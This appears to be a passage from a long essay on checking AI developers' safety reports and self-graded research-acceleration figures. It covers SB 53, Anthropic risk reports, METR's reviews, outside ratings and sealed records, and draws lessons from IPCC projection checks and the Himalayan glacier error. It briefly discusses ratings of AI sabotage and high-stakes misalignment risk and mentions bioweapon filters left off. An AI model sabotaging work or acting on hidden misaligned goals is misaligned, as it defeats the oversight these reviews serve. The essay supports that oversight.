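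California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes more information public. Large developers must publish their frameworks, review them at least yearly, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from public-records requests.

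| Document | How often | Must the developer revisit earlier conclusions? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | Every three to six months | No section of the policy is devoted to this | The public, with redactions |
| EU model report | Updated at least every six months for the most capable models | Yes, if the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
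| EU framework review | At least yearly | It must report failures to follow the framework, but needn't score old forecasts | The AI Office |
| SB 53 framework | Reviewed at least yearly | It must justify material changes | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 summary on internal use | Every three months by default | No | The Office of Emergency Services |

The SB 53 summaries would be the best series for tracking a company's judgement, since a company could produce four comparable summaries a year on the same subject. But only state officials can compare them, and the law doesn't require officials to do so.

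### One risk in two reports

Anthropic's reports cover the risk that AI will automate AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. In February 2026 the company rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe this way as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the rating. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model.

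METR published two versions of this review. One covers the report as METR received it, and the other accounts for the corrections Anthropic was going to make. METR recommends the first. That is the right choice for anyone studying errors, because a review of only the corrected report would not have shown the miscounted answer.

METR also noted that the February report had no specific redactions for it to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. So readers may be unable to check a report even when nothing in it is redacted, because it summarises surveys and tests that only its authors have seen.

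Benzinga (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was describing its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, reports that the risk rating stayed at "low". According to METR's reviews, the rating was "very low" in February and "low" in August, which would be an increase. Even a blogger who recommends reading all 186 pages can get this wrong, so the report would benefit from a table showing the old and new ratings side by side.

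Anthropic also changed the threshold, rewording it in April because the old wording was ambiguous, and the August edition has a section on the change. The problem was how the speedup was reported. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public text with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

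METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I think METR is right. Nobody can measure research speed finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, but a company with a threshold at 2 has a reason to report which side it is on without saying how close it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

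In a 2025 pilot report, which METR (2025) also reviewed, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by two earlier models "very low but not negligible". The closest section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", where the rating has risen from "very low" to "low". The new heading may cover more, because sabotage is something a model does and misalignment is a fault in what it is trying to do. If Anthropic had also rated the August models under the pilot report's definition of sabotage, readers could have seen how much of the rise came from the models rather than from the new heading.

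Anthropic also corrected one of its own conclusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, and that in August the company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Hardly anyone outside the company could have found that mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it could have withheld. His approval was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which no reader of the report can check.

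### Companies measuring their own research

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. The company usually chooses what to count and does the counting, even though the figures look like an ordinary time series.

| Measure | Result | Who defined it | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI | OpenAI |
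| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Goal met in September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic | Anthropic, using its own models' ratings |
| Code merged per contributor per day at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, by counting |

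The 46% figure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, and that choice can change. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage when a finished model answers users. If those were the only two kinds of task, and checks went from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, overall success would rise from about 39% to about 66% with no improvement in the agents.

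The doubling of the success rate could also understate the improvement, since OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. OpenAI could settle this by keeping the March tasks and running October's agents on them.

The "intern" claim is harder to evaluate. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, as described in Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025). That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'*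 (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the result.

Self-grading can work if readers can regrade the evidence, as the *State of AI* scorecard showed. But OpenAI's definition doesn't set a success rate, so a system "can" do three-day tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten. In the October figures, agents working alone failed at most tasks of a few hours, but that doesn't contradict the claim, because an intern gets directions along the way. Human interns might not score better than 46%, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison. For its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, OpenAI could still choose the tasks, the pass mark and an outside judge before it knows how its systems will do.

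Anthropic used models to estimate how much work Claude led. If it rates August's work with a newer model than it used for February's, the standard for "led" may change along with the work being measured. Having the February model score a sample of the August work would take little effort and would help show whether the standard had changed. A human should also rate part of the sample, since two related models may both overestimate Claude's contribution.

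Lines of code are easier to count and harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company warns that its eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. One of its economic models, a Cobb-Douglas function, treats research as a product of coding and everything else:

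research output = (code output)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 50% and code output rises eightfold while other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR found a gain of more than twofold in every model it tried.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that its research was not yet twice as fast. The assumption about code quality may be wrong, or researchers may be getting much more done while still waiting for the same scarce computing power. With only one public number, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

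### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best attempt so far to separate them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

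METR's access was unusually good but had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

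Most, but not all, of METR's team believed in the twofold acceleration that led the *AI 2027* forecasters to revise their dates. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It was based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

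Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but much less sure of its guess that AI was responsible for 80% of it. Staff told METR that AI let them try ideas they would once have skipped, though one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The company was moving twice as fast, so employees were presumably either spending much of their time waiting for something or misjudging their own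 speed.

News reports left out some of the detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's comparison was with an average over 19 months and applied only to well-specified tasks.

METR's figure and the one in Anthropic's August statement measure different things, so METR's does not refute Anthropic's. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whatever the cause, whereas Anthropic estimated how much faster it was going than it would without AI. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is under two, as Anthropic had written three months earlier.

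Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and did so partly with a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The items it saw but couldn't describe include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

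These terms were still better than those for an October review of the August report's misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because readers would never hear of a review that Anthropic had stopped, whereas they can see where a published review has been redacted.

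### How much a later reader can check

A reader in 2028 will be able to test part of METR's assessment. With two more years of public models, they can redraw the trend and see whether growth after October 2025 still looks nearly twice as fast as before, or whether the jump was temporary. They can also check whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low by running more benchmarks on any of its older models that are still available.

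Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. METR dated models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, so a later reader would need those dates as well as the scores to check the claim.

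Later readers probably won't be able to check the 80% share. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and the public can't see the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations. METR also didn't publish any forecasts for future models, so the assessment contains no predictions that readers can check on a particular date. This is a pity, because Anthropic had shown METR forecasts of a future model's results. Comparing those forecasts with the model's scores after its release would be the simplest available test of how well the company understands its own progress.

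Readers can only argue about whether a threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic may disagree. If it later announces a crossing, the date will show when the company decided the threshold had been crossed, which could be months after the models crossed it.

### Ratings by outsiders

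Outside organisations also rate the companies, which avoids self-grading but brings back the problem of changing tests. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

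The study gives a quotation and reasons for each of its 780 scores (12 companies times 65 criteria), so a later reader can dispute a single score without redoing the study. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions. Without change logs and justifications, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, so nobody can later show that they broke a commitment.

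Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure written commitments, not behaviour. A company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing what it does. The scores also depend on how the assessment's four parts are weighted. Suppose a company scores 40% on governance and 10% on each of the other three parts. With equal weights, its total is 17.5%. If the next edition gives governance 40% of the weight and the other parts 20% each, the total rises to 22%, although the company has changed nothing.

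The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index with letter grades from a panel of outside experts. It covers company conduct more broadly than framework ratings do. OpenAI's overall grade rose from D+ in the first edition, in December 2024, to C in July 2025. Between the two editions, the institute changed the indicators and some of the panel members, so the company may have improved, the new indicators may have suited it better, or the new panel may have been more lenient. If the July panel had also graded the December evidence on the July indicators, the institute could have separated improvement from the other two explanations. Raters could do this for two or three companies in each edition without much expense.

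Research on risk management has so far offered little help with checking old assessments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk-management standards include review, monitoring and record-keeping, but the paper leaves these activities out of its survey to keep it manageable.

### Confidentiality and sealed records

Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument should carry weight with people who worry about the speed of AI progress, because publishing ways to speed up research would add to the danger that the assessment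 was meant to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A subpoena would inform legislators once but wouldn't give researchers a series of disclosures to learn from.

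Much of this information should become less sensitive with time. An estimate of algorithmic progress in October 2026 could help a rival now, but will probably be mostly of historical interest by 2029. The company could therefore seal the evidence on the day of publication and open it later. The US Federal Reserve does something similar, releasing full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years.

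As in the forecasting benchmark described earlier, the company can publish a hash of a sealed record to prove that nobody has altered it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the document, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. When the company releases the document, anyone can run the same program and compare the codes. Short entries need random characters added before hashing. Otherwise, a rival who knew that a sealed number lay between 1.00 and 3.00 could hash all 201 possibilities and find the match.

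A fingerprint doesn't ensure that the company will open the record, though. For that, an outside body such as a regulator or national archive needs to hold a copy, with the opening date agreed in advance. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers who redact their published documents to describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. But it doesn't require them to publish that information afterward, so a company could delete the record when it may no longer be sensitive.

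METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss would be a good index for such an archive. Each row could have its own release date. The forecasts of a future model's results could come out with the model, and estimates of algorithmic progress two or three years later. Descriptions of unsolved bottlenecks might have to wait until someone solves the bottlenecks, with a final deadline in case nobody does.

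The most serious objection is that people write less frankly when they know outsiders will eventually read their work. Anthropic's private August text was franker than the public one, and its writers might have been more guarded if they had expected both to be published. Sealing numbers, survey answers and dated forecasts would limit this problem, because they leave less room for careful phrasing than a discussion does. A company would still have to trust the archive's security, and it might reasonably refuse to deposit anything dangerous in the wrong hands, such as ways to get around its bioweapon filters.

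## What climate assessments learned from checking old projections

Climate scientists can look up the assumptions behind a projection from 1990 and compare it with decades of measurements, a kind of check that sealed company records might one day allow for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, published its first assessment in 1990 and finished its sixth cycle in March 2023. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, it reviews other people's research for governments and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists write the assessments in three working groups, which cover the physical science (Working Group I), the effects of climate change (II) and ways to limit it (III).

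The IPCC is a useful case because the outcomes of its early projections are known. It has also been through a public scandal over an error, followed by an outside review and a change in its rules.

### Seventeen old projections

The most thorough check on the projections came from outside the IPCC. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for early papers that gave both a future temperature path and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They then compared the warming each one projected with the warming observed after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest.

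Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the gap between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. After adjustment for actual emissions and other actual influences on warming, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right* dates these 17 projections to 1970–2007, but the newest is from 2001. Hausfather and colleagues analysed the IPCC's 2007 projection separately because they could conclude little about it from ten years of temperatures.

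The adjustment made five projections consistent with observations and one inconsistent, and left the average skill score at 0.69. The one that became inconsistent was J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, which would have rated among the best of the 17 on temperature alone. RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), a post by one of the study's co-authors, explains that Mitchell got the temperature about right because his model was too sensitive and his forecast of the influences on the climate was too low. Several other projections from the 1970s had milder versions of the same two faults.

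The standard for calling a projection "consistent" is also fairly generous. The IPCC's 1990 projection passed the unadjusted test with a skill score of 0.63, which means it missed the observed rate of warming by about 37%. The baseline for these scores was no warming. That was a reasonable baseline in 1970, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling, but by 2001 a continuation of the recent trend would have been much harder to beat. The 17 projections also aren't independent, since three come from one paper and two from another.

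### Separating a wrong input from a wrong model

A climate projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because people emit different amounts from those the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these by looking at warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. The adjustment works like this:

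1. Take the projected temperatures and the projected forcing over the same years.
2. Fit a straight line through them, which gives the degrees of warming for each extra watt.
3. Multiply by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the "implied transient climate response" (TCR).
4. Do the same for the real world, pairing five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of actual forcing to allow for uncertainty in both.
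5. Compare the two results.

As a formula:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The best-known test case is a 1988 paper by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues, which featured in testimony to Congress that year. They published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario B projected about 54% more warming from 1988 to 2017 than occurred. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol.

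Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for each unit of forcing, and the assumed inputs account for the rest of the 54% overestimate. Given the uncertainty in actual forcing, 21% is close enough to count as consistent with observations. The excess is probably not all chance, though. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, notes that the model's long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide was 4.2°C, whereas the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C. It is therefore wrong to blame the whole 54% on either the model or the inputs alone.

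The same paper shows where the method breaks down. All three scenarios came from one model, so the adjustment ought to give the same answer for each. Using the published skill scores to estimate the warming errors gives something rather different:

| Scenario | Forcing compared with reality | Warming compared with reality | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (high emissions) | Rose 97% faster | About 62% too high | About 18% too low |
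| B (middle) | Rose 27% faster | About 54% too high | About 21% too high |
| C (drastic cuts) | Roughly flat after 2000 | About 34% too low | About 72% too high |

Because the oceans take decades to warm, temperatures lag behind forcing that rises very fast and keep climbing for a while after forcing stops rising. Scenario C therefore combines continued warming with almost no new forcing, which makes the model look far too sensitive. The adjustment is reliable only when the assumed inputs were reasonably close to the real ones. They were for most of the 17 projections, in which forcing rose no more than 1.3 times as fast as the estimated real forcing.

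Stephen Schneider used this kind of diagnosis to correct his own work. In 1971 he and Ichtiaque Rasool published a projection with far too little warming, one of the three that failed even after adjustment. Schneider identified faults in the physics in 1975, and in 1981 he and Starley Thompson published a new calculation, which raised the skill score for warming per unit of forcing from 0.42 to 0.82. He did not have to wait for the temperatures of the 1980s, because the error was in a calculation he could inspect.

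### When the IPCC compares its own reports

The IPCC has also checked its own earlier projections. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common claims against climate science, reproduces a chart from the 2013 report that compares the projected ranges from the first four reports with three temperature records. Few AI assessments include a comparison like this. By the 2013 report, the world had warmed by about 0.15°C per decade since 1990, within the projected range of about 0.10 to 0.35°C. The top of that range is three and a half times the bottom, so the chart is better evidence that the early reports weren't badly wrong than that they were precise.

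Hausfather's report-by-report comparison gives single figures for each headline projection:

| IPCC report | Scenario used | Years compared | Projected rate of warming against observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Business as usual | 1970–2016 | 17% too high |
| 1995 | IS92a | 1990–2016 | 28% too low |
| 2001 | A2 | 1970–2016 | 14% too low |
| 2007 | A1B | 1970–2016 | 8% too high |
| 2013 | Concentration pathways | Since 1970 | 16% too high, or 9% with matched measurements |

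The reports used four different families of scenario, so the inputs changed along with the models, and the table is not clear evidence of steady improvement up to 2007. The 1990 report assumed 418 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2016, and the actual level was 404. The 1995 report assumed 405, yet its temperature projection was the furthest off, so a better emissions forecast evidently didn't guarantee a better temperature projection.

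The years compared matter at least as much. For 1970–2016 Hausfather put the excess warming in Hansen's Scenario B at about 30%. When he and his colleagues started the clock at publication, the excess was 54%. Nothing about the projection had changed, but the longer period includes 18 years that had already happened when Hansen's team wrote the paper. The 2001 and 2007 projections in the table get even more help of this kind, since their models ran on estimates of actual history up to 2000. (Dividing out the forcing error is a good check here. For the longer period it was about 10%, which leaves 1.30/1.10, or 18%, close to the 21% from the later study.)

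A chart of projections also needs a reference period, the years over which projections and observations are aligned. Aligning them on a single year that was 0.1°C warmer than the trend makes every later observation look 0.1°C too cool beside the projections, equal to about seven years of warming at 0.15°C per decade. Hausfather used the average for 1970–1990 so that no single year could shift the comparison much.

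A fair check also required comparing the same kind of temperature. Models usually report air temperature everywhere, whereas observations combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface, which rises slightly more slowly. Matching the two cut the 2013 report's apparent error from 16% to 9%. Without this adjustment, readers would have blamed the models for error that came from the mismatch in measurements.

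### Likelihood, confidence and the people who read them

IPCC authors attach set phrases to their findings. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an outside review by a body that the world's science academies set up, lists the likelihood terms in the 2007 report:

| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |
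| Extremely likely | Over 95% | Extremely unlikely | Under 5% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Unlikely | Under 33% |

The middle of the likelihood scale had two terms, "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "about as likely as not" (33–66%). An event with a probability of 55% fits both.

Authors also had a confidence scale for how sure they were, from "very high" (at least 9 chances in 10) through "high" (about 8 in 10) down to "very low" (less than 1 in 10). A third scale described, without numbers, how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed. Working Group I mostly used the likelihood scale, Working Group II mostly used the confidence scale, and Working Group III used only the evidence and agreement scale.

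The InterAcademy Council couldn't see what separate scales for likelihood and confidence achieved. For example, we can have very high confidence that two dice are extremely unlikely to show a double six, but it is simpler to say that a double six is extremely unlikely.

Vague findings with high confidence ratings were a worse problem. Authors can always justify "high confidence" by making a finding vaguer. Working Group II gave "very high confidence" to the claim that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change". The InterAcademy Council accepted that this might well be true but objected to giving it a probability. It objected in the same way to many of the 71 conclusions on future impacts, which named no date and no amount of warming.

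Readers don't reliably understand the phrases either. The InterAcademy Council cites experiments in which people read terms such as "very unlikely" in widely different ways, even with the table of probabilities in front of them. They may underestimate the chance of likely events and overestimate the chance of unlikely ones when given only the words. They did better when the number appeared beside the word, so the Council recommended printing both. British readers have an extra difficulty, because "likely" covers a lower range on PHIA's scale for intelligence assessments than on the IPCC's.

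Hausfather and colleagues graded temperature paths, and the InterAcademy Council examined how authors chose their ratings, but neither tested the calibration of the likelihood statements by comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes. Many of these statements depend on an emissions scenario or concern the late twenty-first century, so a grader would have to start with the few that had an early date. One of these was the "high confidence" claim that in some African countries yields from rain-fed farming could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". The InterAcademy Council pointed out that "up to" arguably makes the claim certain to be true.

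The open-ended terms are also an obstacle to grading. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, so if 99 out of 100 "likely" findings came true, they would still fit the definition. A grader could therefore detect overconfidence but not excessive caution. PHIA's bands have upper limits, so they avoid this problem.

### How 2035 got into print

The most notorious error in the series misstated the existing evidence, and readers could have caught it as soon as the report was published. In 2007 Working Group II wrote that if warming continued at its current rate, the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". In the next sentence, it contradicted this by writing that their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The starting figure was also wrong, since the Himalayan glaciers covered only about 33,000 square kilometres.

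In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced the second sentence to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. He had apparently been writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. They traced the first sentence through a report by the environmental group WWF and a *New Scientist* article to an unpublished study that gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. To vanish by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did from 1960 to 1999.

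Yale Climate Connections (2010) made a good case that the error reached the IPCC by a different route. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed nearly the same two sentences, with 2350 already changed to 2035. The IPCC's table of shrinking glaciers also matches the magazine's, entry by entry and in the same order, apart from one addition. Both tables say that a glacier that retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years did so at 135 metres a year. The correct rate, which the WWF report gives, is about 23; dividing by 21 instead of 121 produces 135. The IPCC authors therefore probably copied from the magazine and added the WWF citation later, after a reviewer complained about the lack of references.

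The reviewers noticed that something was wrong. One wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied that they had failed to clarify this, but did not change the text. Another reviewer pointed to research showing that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing, and the authors replied that they couldn't get the papers. According to Yale Climate Connections, the authors said they had revised the section in response to eight comments, but for five of them the final text was unchanged. Georg Kaser, a Working Group I author who later co-wrote the letter with Cogley, says he warned the IPCC in 2006.

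India's government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference. The authors removed it from that summary but left it in the chapter and in a longer technical summary. Someone had judged the claim too weak for policymakers, but nobody went back to check whether it was true.

The authors were also very busy. The Asia chapter alone drew 1,553 comments over two drafts. In Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*, Harold Shapiro, who chaired the InterAcademy Council's review, guessed that the authors may simply have been overwhelmed.

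Few people noticed the error until November 2009. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reports that a discussion among scientists about a new glacier study led Cogley to look up the sources. In its statement of 20 January 2010, the IPCC (2010) regretted the "poor application" of its procedures and called the estimates "poorly substantiated", but it didn't say outright that the date was wrong or give a better one. Weeks later, readers could still download the section with no warning on it.

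### The 2010 review and the error procedure

The InterAcademy Council could reconstruct all this because the IPCC had kept every review comment and every reply. It found two failures of review. The authors hadn't considered the comments properly, and the review editors, whose job is to make sure that they do, hadn't insisted. Its recommendations included the following:

- Review editors should use their full authority, and should pick out the most important comments for authors to answer in detail.
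- Authors should flag sources that nobody has peer-reviewed.
- Authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explain where each probability came from.
- A small executive committee, including outsiders, should be able to approve minor corrections between the IPCC's annual meetings.

It also noted that the people in charge of writing each report choose its review editors, so the review isn't fully independent. It left open who else could choose them.

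The IPCC adopted a formal procedure for errors in May 2011 and amended it in 2013. Under the IPCC (2011) protocol, anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat, which logs it. The current leaders of the relevant working group then either agree that it deserves no action or consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors agree that they made a mistake, they write a correction for the IPCC's website.

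If they disagree, a small group that includes two members of the IPCC's elected leadership reviews the case. If that doesn't settle it, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter and no leading role in either the old assessment or the current one. If the experts can't bring everyone to agreement either, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum" to tell readers that a complaint is unresolved. Before posting any correction to a chapter, the working group's leaders have to check whether the summary for policymakers needs one too.

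This is a serious procedure, and readers can use the IPCC's *Errata* page to report errors down to the page and line. But it has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to learn from the results. The log is internal, so outsiders see the corrections but not the complaints that the IPCC rejected. The process is also slow. A dispute that goes all the way to outside experts has four stages, each with a two-month deadline, so it can take eight months before anyone writes the correction.

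The protocol also deliberately covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time (IPCC, 2024). Nobody can use it to report that a projection failed. It applies to the glacier claim but not to the 1990 report's overestimate of carbon dioxide.

That distinction is worth keeping because it separates carelessness from bad luck. A procedure based on it would catch the slip about eight-hour engineering tasks in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, but not the report's 100-fold projection for computing power, even if that projection turns out badly wrong. If a series had only this procedure, every slip could be corrected without anyone discovering that its projections were always too low. In climate science, Hausfather and colleagues checked old projections for this kind of error as independent researchers, on their own initiative.

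### What carries over to AI

Keeping inputs separate from the model is the climate practice that carries over best to AI assessments. Hausfather and colleagues could adjust a projection from 1970 only because its author had printed the carbon dioxide levels he assumed. If AI forecasters record the growth they expect in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency, which takes a few lines of text, later graders can make the same kind of adjustment.

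They could do less with those lines than climate scientists can. The adjustment works in climate science because physics ties warming to forcing, and the relationship stays roughly the same from one decade to the next. No theory predicts how much more capable an AI system becomes with ten times the computing power, and better algorithms keep changing the answer by a very uncertain amount. If an AI forecast still misses after a grader puts in the actual computing power, the cause could be the algorithms, the tests or the forecaster's whole picture of how progress happens. An AI version of the implied TCR would mostly measure how fast the ratio of capability gains to growth in computing power was changing.

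AI assessments also lack a measure as stable as temperature. The five temperature records that Hausfather and colleagues used are similar, and a degree meant the same thing in 1990 as in 2017. By contrast, METR's estimate of the trend since 2023 became about a quarter steeper when METR changed its tasks. Climate scientists had to correct by about 7% for the difference between air and seawater temperatures, and they wrote several papers about it. AI assessors have to deal with much larger and more frequent breaks in their measurements.

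In one respect, AI forecasts are easier to learn from than climate projections, because their errors can show up sooner. Ten years of temperatures were too few to judge the IPCC's 2007 projection, because natural ups and downs hide the trend. AI test scores can change so much in a year or two that a bad forecast is obvious while the forecasters are still in the job. They can find out what they got wrong in time to use it, which most of the climate modellers of the 1970s couldn't.

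The speed of AI progress makes corrections harder, though. At the pace METR most recently estimated, time horizons would double twice during an eight-month dispute. An AI series could adopt the IPCC's use of outside experts and its "Contested Erratum" notice, but it would have to post the notice when the complaint arrives instead of when the dispute ends.

The lesson about sources needs adapting for AI. After the glacier affair, many people concluded that the IPCC should rely on peer-reviewed work, and Cogley and colleagues wrote that peer review would have prevented the errors. An AI assessment that used only peer-reviewed work would leave out most company reports and test results, and would be out of date on the day it appeared. The copied sentence got through partly because its source was a magazine, but also because nobody opened Kotlyakov's paper, where the date was 2350. Checking a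 number against its original source takes a few minutes, and works as well for a company's blog post as for a journal.

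## Whether routine review improves energy, economic and political forecasts

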